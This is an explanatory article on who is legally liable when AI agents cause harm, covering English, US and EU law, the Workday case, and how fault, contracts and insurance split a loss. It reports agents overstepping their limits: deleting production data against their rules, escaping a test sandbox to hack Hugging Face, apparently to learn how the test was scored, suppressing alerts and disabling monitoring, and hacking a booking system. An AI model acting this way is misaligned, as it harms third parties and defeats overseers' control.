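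English negligence law usually doesn't compensate people who lose money without suffering injury or property damage, unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for protecting them from that kind of loss. Many American courts apply a similar rule. Agents that handle bookings, refunds and records will often cause such losses, so a customer without a contract may have no claim in negligence even if the deployer was careless.

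A claimant's own carelessness can also reduce the damages. Mishcon de Reya cites the Taskforce's example of someone who asks an AI to plan a driving route and follows it despite knowing it leads through serious hazards another route would avoid.

### Duties that a company cannot hand over

Some duties, which English lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a company whoever does the work. For example, an employer must provide a safe system of work, and a hospital must treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concludes that a company with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm that the company had to prevent, even if allowing the AI's use was not negligent. A hospital trust could not avoid liability by proving that a developer's tool was defective.

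The Taskforce's conclusion goes somewhat further than the existing cases. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully. The court's test required the contractor to have been negligent, and an AI cannot be negligent in law. If no human was careless either, a court would need another standard, such as whether the same action would have been negligent if a doctor had taken it.

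A hospital's sign-off on an agent may reduce the chance of harm without giving the hospital a legal defense. Whoever signs off should compare the remaining risk with what the hospital could afford to pay patients, because choosing the agent carefully may not reduce the damages.

### Harm with several causes

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This test works well enough in a case like PocketOS, where either a token with narrower permissions or a delay at Railway would have prevented the loss. It can fail when several companies contribute to the same harm.

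Suppose a hospital's emergency alert system fails if it receives more than 1,000 requests a minute. Five companies carelessly let their agents send it 300 requests a minute each, 1,500 in total. The system fails, and a patient is injured because help arrives late. If any one company had stopped its agent, the other four would still have sent 1,200 requests, so each company can argue that its agent made no difference. Under the ordinary test of causation, the patient could lose against all five.

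English law has an exception for such cases, called material contribution to damage. If several parties each broke a duty of care and together caused a single harm, a court may hold one of them liable for its material contribution, even if that contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed this as a general rule, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. Deka Chambers notes that the harm must still depend on the wrongdoers' combined actions. The patient would also need to prove that each company owed a duty and broke it, so a company that had tested its agent's request rate and set a sensible limit might have a defense.

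### The defense that California abolished

In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts told Bloomberg it is unclear whether the developer or the business using an agent would be liable. State law mainly governs liability for negligence, and California has settled one part of the question.

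Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or another legal wrong, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

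If a rental firm had sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not have defended itself by arguing that the agent deleted the volume on its own. It could still have argued that it had no reason to expect that a token for web domains could be used to delete storage, and that Railway and Anysphere were partly at fault.

A barred argument will sometimes be hard to separate from a permitted one. A deployer cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously, but it can try to show that, given the tests it ran, no reasonable company would have expected the agent's action. Much of the evidence for the two arguments could be the same, and courts will have to decide how far a defendant can use it. The rule on sharing fault is clearer. It refers to the fault of another "person or entity", so a deployer presumably cannot ask a jury to assign 30% of the fault to the agent and reduce the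 plaintiff's damages by that amount.

Both sides are likely to use a sign-off as evidence of whether the harm was foreseeable. A plaintiff can point to a risk that the approver accepted, and the deployer can point to a test that found no sign of risk. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that plaintiffs may also cite a company's AI policies as the standard of care it failed to meet.

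### Regulators and laws that require intent

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also objects to companies blaming their agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he compared an agent to a tool and said that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He added that when companies had described systems escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were following someone's instructions.

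According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Reuters understood Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents. Hennis points out that when a company deploys an agent, the person instructing it is often on the company's own staff.

The comparison with a tool is less useful when nobody asked for the harmful action. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything, for example. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. An investigator who looked only for an instruction would miss the people who left the token in a file and gave that token such broad permissions.

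Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, and his record suggests he is somewhat cautious about extending liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He did not think a company should be liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC's reported investigation into recent agent incidents concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an AI model evaluator, so it gives little indication of how the agency would treat an ordinary deployer.

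The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which a company can break without meaning to. If a retailer's agent regularly misleads customers about their refunds, the retailer cannot defend itself merely by showing that the person who signed off on the agent expected accurate answers. Customers cannot sue under the federal ban, but many states have consumer protection laws that let them sue.

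Other statutes require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to cover agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. If the retailer's agent guessed a supplier's password to trace a late delivery, the retailer would have intended to trace the delivery but not to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by Stanciuc, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, with nobody liable. Prosecutors could use a badly written sign-off as evidence of the retailer's intent, for example if Keller had approved an agent to "use any login it can find".

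### What the EU's AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Most cover only high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that rejects job applicants for the retailer probably is.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Hennis explains. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, usually the vendor. Article 26 also requires the deployer to:

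- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider if it may present a serious risk;
- make sure that the input data suit the system's purpose, as far as the deployer controls them;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

A sign-off can record who is assigned each of these tasks, but the deployer still has to carry them out. If the form names a recruiter as the overseer but the recruiter has no power to reverse the agent's rejections, the deployer has not met the requirement that the overseer have authority.

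Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes on a provider's much heavier duties, including technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A retailer that bought a general office agent and set it to rank job applicants could become a provider without writing any code. The approver should therefore check what the vendor intended the agent for, and require a new review before anyone uses it for something else.

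These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postponed their start from August 2, 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of products covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

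Authorities will be able to fine a deployer that breaks Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small businesses. The Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive but later withdrew it, so claims against deployers depend mainly on national law, as in the Munich case. EU rules on defective products, which the next section covers, mostly concern manufacturers.

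### An agent that does what its approver had forbidden

Suppose the retailer also sells child car seats, and Keller has forbidden the refund agent to give safety advice. Her team adds this rule to the agent's instructions, but no software enforces it. A parent requests a refund for a seat with a cracked buckle and asks whether the seat is safe to use until a new one arrives. The agent says it is. The buckle fails in a minor collision, and the child is injured.

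If a human employee had given this advice carelessly, the ban would probably not have protected the retailer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused a crash, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The employer was still liable because the driver was doing his job, though badly. That rule doesn't extend to the agent, because in English law nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The family has to show that Keller, her team or the retailer was careless.

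Keller's ban on safety advice could help the family, because she would not have written it unless she had realized that the agent might give such advice. The retailer would therefore struggle to argue that the answer was unforeseeable, and the dispute would be about whether a written instruction was a reasonable precaution. If the assessor had asked the agent 500 safety questions before launch, and the agent had passed every one to staff, the retailer would have a strong defense. If nobody had tested the ban, the family could argue that the retailer knew about the danger and did almost nothing to prevent it. They could also point out that a simple filter could have sent any message containing words such as "crack" or "safe" to a person.

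The parent's ignorance of the ban would not protect the retailer. The parent had asked the retailer's own service about the retailer's own product and had no way of knowing that safety questions were not allowed. *Moffatt* suggests that a court would treat the answer as the retailer's. A clear notice next to the chat window would improve the retailer's position by making it less reasonable to rely on the answer.

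In California, the retailer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously against its instructions. It could still argue that the collision would have injured the child even with a sound buckle, that the parent should not have used a visibly damaged seat, or that the vendor had changed the model without warning. The last argument would be stronger if the retailer had repeated its tests regularly and the agent had passed them until the change.

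The retailer would be in a much worse position if the agent had given safety advice before. If a January log contained such an answer, the retailer could easily have foreseen a similar one in February. Keller's form lets any shift supervisor cut off the agent's access to payments, but it doesn't authorize anyone to turn off the chat.

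## When the vendor or the model developer is liable

A person harmed by an agent may want to claim against the vendor that built the agent or the developer that trained its model, because the deployer may have no money, have limited its liability by contract, or have done nothing careless. Suppose the retailer's refund agent tells a parent that a cracked car seat is safe, the child is injured, and the retailer goes bankrupt. The family would then need to claim against the vendor or the developer.

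### Negligence by vendors and developers in England

The family has no contract with either company, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that liability is harder to decide without one. The family would have to prove negligence.

A case against the vendor or the model developer is harder to prove than one against the retailer. The retailer answered the parent's question on its own website, but the vendor never dealt with the parent, and the model developer may not know that the retailer exists. To show carelessness, the family needs records of how these companies trained and tested their systems, and the companies hold those records. Each company can also blame decisions others made later. The vendor can point out that the retailer banned safety advice without enforcing the ban, and the developer can blame both that failure and the vendor's instructions.

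According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that application developers may owe a duty of care if they know their AI will be used in a specific context. It also concludes that developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses. For example, a vendor that sells customer-service agents to shops knows that shoppers ask whether products are safe. The developer of the underlying model cannot test every use, because its customers also use the model to write poems, code and legal letters.

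Model developers, like deployers, are likely to be liable for an AI's foreseeable autonomous acts. Their own safety research will often make such acts foreseeable. A company that has published tests in which its model deleted files without permission can hardly argue that nobody expected this. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, for example by warning its customers. Testing less would be a poor way to avoid liability, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

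The Taskforce is more lenient about misuse by criminals, but a developer may be liable if it could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, gives up that ability, so a claimant would probably have to argue that publishing them was itself careless.

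Software updates could also support the view that an application developer has assumed a duty of care, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists among findings that some may consider surprising. If a court agreed, the vendor's users might be able to recover purely financial losses as well.

England also has a strict liability law for defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it probably does not cover software that a vendor supplies over the internet.

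### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes this doubt by expressly including software in its definition of a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A later section covers the rules that can make these points easier to prove.

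The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain its purpose. They state that the directive covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, which could be a problem for the family with the car seat. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

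A vendor could argue that its agent's answer about the car seat was also just information. The family could reply that the software was defective because it generated a dangerous answer, whereas a newspaper only carries what someone wrote. The Directive does not settle this. The family would have a simpler case if the agent had caused the injury through an action, such as switching off a heating system in winter.

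### Manufacturers and components

Under the Directive, a company can be a manufacturer by developing a product, selling another company's product under its own name, or developing a product for its own use. A retailer that builds its own refund agent could therefore be liable as both deployer and manufacturer.

A vendor's agent usually runs on another company's model, which would count as a component. If that model is defective, the vendor is liable for the resulting damage. The model developer is also liable if the model made the agent defective, unless the developer can prove that the agent's design or the vendor's instructions to the developer were to blame. For example, a vendor might let its agent unlock a customer's front door without confirmation. If the model misinterpreted a remark and the agent let in a burglar, the developer would argue that the vendor should have required confirmation.

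Something a customer connects to an agent counts as a component for which the vendor is responsible only if the vendor supplied it or agreed to its connection. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. But a court judging whether the agent was defective must still consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A vendor that expects its agent to work with online storage should therefore consider what happens if the agent finds a powerful access token.

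A deployer can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's agreement and then puts it to use. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A gym that turned a booking agent into an exercise adviser for heart patients might meet this test, although it is unclear whether new written instructions alone would count as a modification. The gym would have a defense if the defect was in a part it had not changed.

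The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds a model supplied this way into an agent and sells the agent, an injured person can claim against the vendor but not against the model's developer. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data for most purposes. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

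Many leading model developers are based outside the EU. The injured person can still claim against them, but may prefer a defendant in the EU, such as the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product can be liable. But when a business buys an agent directly from a Californian website, there may be no such company, because software doesn't need to be stored in a warehouse or shipped.

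### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's foreseeable uses, its instructions, its intended users, and how any ability to keep learning affected it. A safer later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

This test will be difficult to apply to an agent that is usually right. If one kettle in a million explodes because of a faulty part, that kettle is defective even though the others are safe. But if an agent gives one dangerous answer in a million, every customer is using the same software, so a court would have to decide whether software with that error rate is as safe as people are entitled to expect. The vendor might point out that human shop assistants make more mistakes.

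A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defense if the defect came from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, as most agent vendors can. If a vendor gave the retailer's agent a new model in March, the vendor could be liable for a defect the agent did not have in December.

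A manufacturer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. A model developer might argue that no known test finds every dangerous behavior. But the standard is objective, so showing that its own tests found nothing would not be enough. If outside researchers could have found the weakness with a published method, the defense would probably fail.

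Vendors have less protection from liability for criminals' actions under the Directive than the Taskforce suggests they have under English negligence law. If an attacker's hidden instructions and a defect in the agent together cause damage, the attacker's part does not reduce the vendor's liability. The vendor also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A court may reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault.

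### The losses that the Directive leaves out

Only people can be injured parties under the Directive, not companies, although an insurer that has compensated a victim may claim in the victim's place. An injured person can recover losses that result from:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
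- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the EU has dropped the €500 threshold for property damage, so people can bring smaller claims, and has removed caps on compensation for injuries.

The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. Even if the PocketOS deletion had happened in the EU under the new rules, the rental businesses could not have claimed for their booking records because they used the records for work. Their customers could not have claimed either, because they lost time and perhaps money but suffered no injury or property damage. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, that person could claim the cost of restoring them, but would usually have no financial loss to claim if a free backup existed.

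Businesses that lose bookings or records will have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The withdrawn AI liability directive would have made some negligence claims easier to prove.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Some summaries, including Gibson Dunn's, give December 9 because they predate a correction the EU published in May. Products already on the market remain under the old rules, but Gibson Dunn warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A person injured in 2027 may therefore have to find out which version of an agent was running and when the vendor released it.

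Each member state also has to change its own law. As of March 2026, only Germany and the Netherlands had published proposals, according to Gibson Dunn. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, had scheduled a vote on the government's bill for October 8. If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit its requirements as far as they can.

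### Mobley's case against Workday

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas it expressed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state bill on product liability for the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

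Job applicants have tried a different way to hold a vendor liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and says every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. Workday, which was not the employer, argued that discrimination laws did not apply to a software vendor.

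Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" has its legal meaning here, so it refers to Workday, not its software. Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It did not matter whether Workday used people or software to do that job.

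Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, applicants would apparently have nobody to sue for it.

In the ruling, Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. On that reasoning, a vendor whose agent decides for itself which applicants to reject is more exposed to liability than one that sells a simple filter. The ruling does not establish that Workday discriminated, because at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. It also depends on the wording of employment laws, so it would not help the family with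 the car seat.

On June 22, 2026, Lin expanded the case by allowing claims under California law from applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

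More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject the plaintiffs' request to bring more group claims, which the company says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on both requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

Workday argues that its customers choose which features to enable and their recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end that way, so this comparison does not show whether the software changed anyone's chances. The argument about recruiters is stronger, because it is hard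 to see how Workday caused a rejection if the recruiter read every application and ignored the software's ranking.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

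Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations during tests. In OpenAI's case, the developer was running its own agents, so it could not blame a vendor's design or a deployer's carelessness. The relevant sign-off was the approval of the test, because OpenAI had not yet sold the agents' services for that work.

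California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that the company made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, which California law defines as an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

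The nuisance claim lets the state sue over a danger to the public without having a contract with OpenAI. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. Other states' courts have been more cautious. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because the company did not control its products after selling them. OpenAI would have difficulty making that argument because it was operating the agents itself.

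Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited the company's detailed technical reports as evidence that it takes the problem seriously, and said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If courts treat such reports mainly as admissions, other developers may publish less.

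OpenAI cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the agents acted autonomously, because the state's ban on that defense also covers developers. It can still argue that isolating the test was a reasonable precaution and that it could not have foreseen an attack through an unknown flaw. The state would probably answer that an AI company testing agents' hacking skills should expect them to look for unknown flaws.

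Other states may follow. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. Boone's account, in which the model escaped from a test, is more precise. The difference matters legally because releasing a dangerous product is a different mistake from failing to contain an experiment.

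### Whether developers should pay even if they were careful

Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, without anyone being liable. For example, Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Criminal intent would be hard to prove because the user hadn't asked for a hack. The person who lost the place could not win a negligence claim either if the user, the vendor and the developer had all been reasonably careful.

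Two proposals in Congress would change what a claimant has to prove against a developer. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a claimant would still have to show fault. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would impose a form of strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

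Suppose a developer's agent has a 3% chance each year of breaking into another company and causing $10 million of damage, for an expected cost of $300,000 a year. Better monitoring would cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance to 1% and the expected damage to $100,000. A court would probably consider it careless not to spend $100,000 to prevent $200,000 of expected damage, so a developer liable for break-ins caused by its carelessness would have good reason to buy the monitoring.

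The two proposals differ over the remaining 1%. Under a reasonable-care rule, the developer has met its duty once it buys the monitoring, and the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that damage, so it has a reason to look for further precautions that no court would know to demand, and to delay a release if it cannot find any. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability partly because developers do not yet know how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so even a careful developer may leave a large risk.

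Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers without new legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they probably won't do so if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the victim may not need to explain how its software works. That weakens the argument that AI is too opaque for negligence claims, but it would not help a victim if the developer had been careful.

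Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers existing law to new rules, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable "for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this sounds closer to Trahan's draft than to existing negligence law, because Bessent did not limit liability to careless creators.

Critics often object that strict liability would discourage innovation. A developer earns a small fee from each use of a general-purpose model but could owe millions for one accident in an industry it knows nothing about. The developer might raise its prices, refuse to serve hospitals or stop publishing model weights. Large companies could insure themselves or absorb the losses, so the rule might also protect them from smaller competitors.

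Medical implants provide some evidence for this concern. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) found that the suppliers' increased liability risk caused a large fall in new implant patents. Like DuPont, a model developer supplies one component to many businesses it does not control. But an implant maker was a minor customer for DuPont, whereas agents are central to AI companies' business, so these companies have much more reason to stay in the market and make their products safer.

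Supporters can also reply that someone bears the cost of accidents under either rule. If developers do not pay it, people who never chose to use the agent may have to. A higher price for using agents in hospitals could reflect the danger there. This reply is weaker when an agent prevents more accidents than it causes, because the developer would pay for the accidents but could not charge everyone who benefited.

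Critics also argue that the deployer is often better placed to prevent harm. Making Anthropic pay for the PocketOS deletion, for example, would have done little to encourage PocketOS or Railway to limit the token or protect the backups. Lior, however, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

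The case for holding the developer liable depends on the kind of harm. A developer decides how good its model is at hacking and can test this before any customer uses it, so the Hawley–Murphy bill places the duty on a company that can reduce the risk. But the deployer decides which databases an agent can delete, so if Trahan's draft became law, developers would want deployers to reimburse them for losses like PocketOS's. Otherwise, a deployer could save money on safeguards and leave the developer to pay for the loss.

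## How fault shares, contracts and insurance divide the loss

If a deployer, a vendor and a model developer are all liable for the same loss, a court decides what each owes the injured party. Their contracts can then move much of the cost from one company to another, and insurance may pay some of the rest.

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to run its heating and water systems, and the agent reopens a valve that a plumber had closed for repairs. Water floods the furniture shop next door and ruins $1,000,000 of stock. The shop sues, and the court finds that the hotel, the agent's vendor and the model's developer were all careless. It assigns 60% of the fault to the hotel, which gave the agent control of the valve without an alarm, 30% to the vendor, whose agent ignored maintenance locks, and 10% to the developer, which knew that its model tended to undo other people's changes and had not warned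 the vendor.

### Who pays the injured party

Under proportionate liability, each company owes the shop only its own share, so the hotel pays $600,000, the vendor $300,000 and the developer $100,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the shop does not recover the vendor's $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of the three. It would probably choose the hotel, which is next door and easy to sue. The hotel can then claim contribution, which means making the other two companies reimburse it for their shares. If both pay in full, the hotel still bears $600,000. The two rules give different results only when one of the companies cannot pay or does not have to. The shop bears that shortfall under proportionate liability, while the other companies bear it under joint and several liability.

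Joint and several liability can be harsh on a company that was only slightly at fault. The shop could demand the full $1,000,000 from the developer, which might be much richer than the hotel. But the shop was not at fault, and the companies can at least choose whom they do business with.

English law generally makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable when they cause the same damage and nobody can separate their effects. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court sets the contribution it considers just, given each party's responsibility. A company normally has two years after a judgment or settlement to claim contribution.

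Contribution is available only from someone who is also liable to the victim. A&O Shearman notes, for example, that a hospital trust required to compensate a patient for a faulty diagnostic tool would have to seek contribution from the tool's developer. The trust would recover nothing under the Act if the developer had taken reasonable care and was not liable to the patient on any other ground.

In the United States, how much each defendant owes depends on the state. In Colorado, a careless defendant generally owes only its own share, so the hotel would pay $600,000. In Texas, a defendant with more than 50% of the fault can owe the full amount, so the shop could collect $1,000,000 from the hotel but only $300,000 from the vendor. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as ruined stock, but not to losses such as pain and suffering, so the shop could collect the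 full amount from the developer even though the developer's share is 10%.

The EU's new product liability rules also make manufacturers jointly and severally liable to an injured person. Under an exception for small software companies, a manufacturer that builds such a company's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim any compensation from that company.

### How a cap changes the result

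Suppose the hotel pays the vendor $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The hotel has also accepted the model developer's terms, which exclude this kind of loss. The shop signed neither contract, so neither reduces what it can collect, but they can reduce what the hotel recovers from the vendor and developer. If the shop collects $1,000,000 from the hotel, the hotel gets $60,000 from the vendor and nothing from the developer, and bears the remaining $940,000.

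The table shows who bears the loss under different assumptions. In the rows on joint and several liability, the shop collects from the hotel first.

| Situation | Hotel | Vendor | Developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability, everyone pays | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate liability, vendor bankrupt | $600,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability, no contract limits | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
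| Joint and several liability, cap and exclusion both apply | $940,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, only the vendor's cap applies | $840,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The last row is realistic because many deployers deal only with a vendor. If the hotel never agreed to the developer's terms, the developer probably cannot use them against the hotel.

The wording of the cap matters too. England's 1978 Act lets companies limit or exclude contribution by contract, but a court must be satisfied that they did so. A clause that limits "damages for breach of this agreement" might not cover the hotel's claim for contribution, because that claim arises under the Act, not from a breach of the agreement. The hotel could then recover the vendor's full $300,000.

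Many liability caps apply to both sides. If the shop sued the vendor instead, the vendor would pay $1,000,000 and might recover only $60,000 from the hotel, even though the hotel's share of the fault was twice the vendor's. The shop's choice of defendant would then determine which company bore most of the loss. A vendor can avoid this if the customer agrees to cover certain claims against it (an indemnity) and the contract exempts that promise from the cap.

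### The terms that model developers offer

Model developers publish standard terms for businesses, though large customers may be able to negotiate their own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that use its models or build products on them. OpenAI published a comparable services agreement in May 2025 and replaced it with a version dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, quotes an exclusion of indirect losses from the newer version, and its automated summary lists a liability cap of twelve months' payments.

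| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises about quality | None. The service comes "as is". | The service will match its documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it comes "as is". |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and lost data | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
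| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Payments for the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |
| Claims that the developer covers | Claims that the customer's paid use or the model's output infringes intellectual property | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property |
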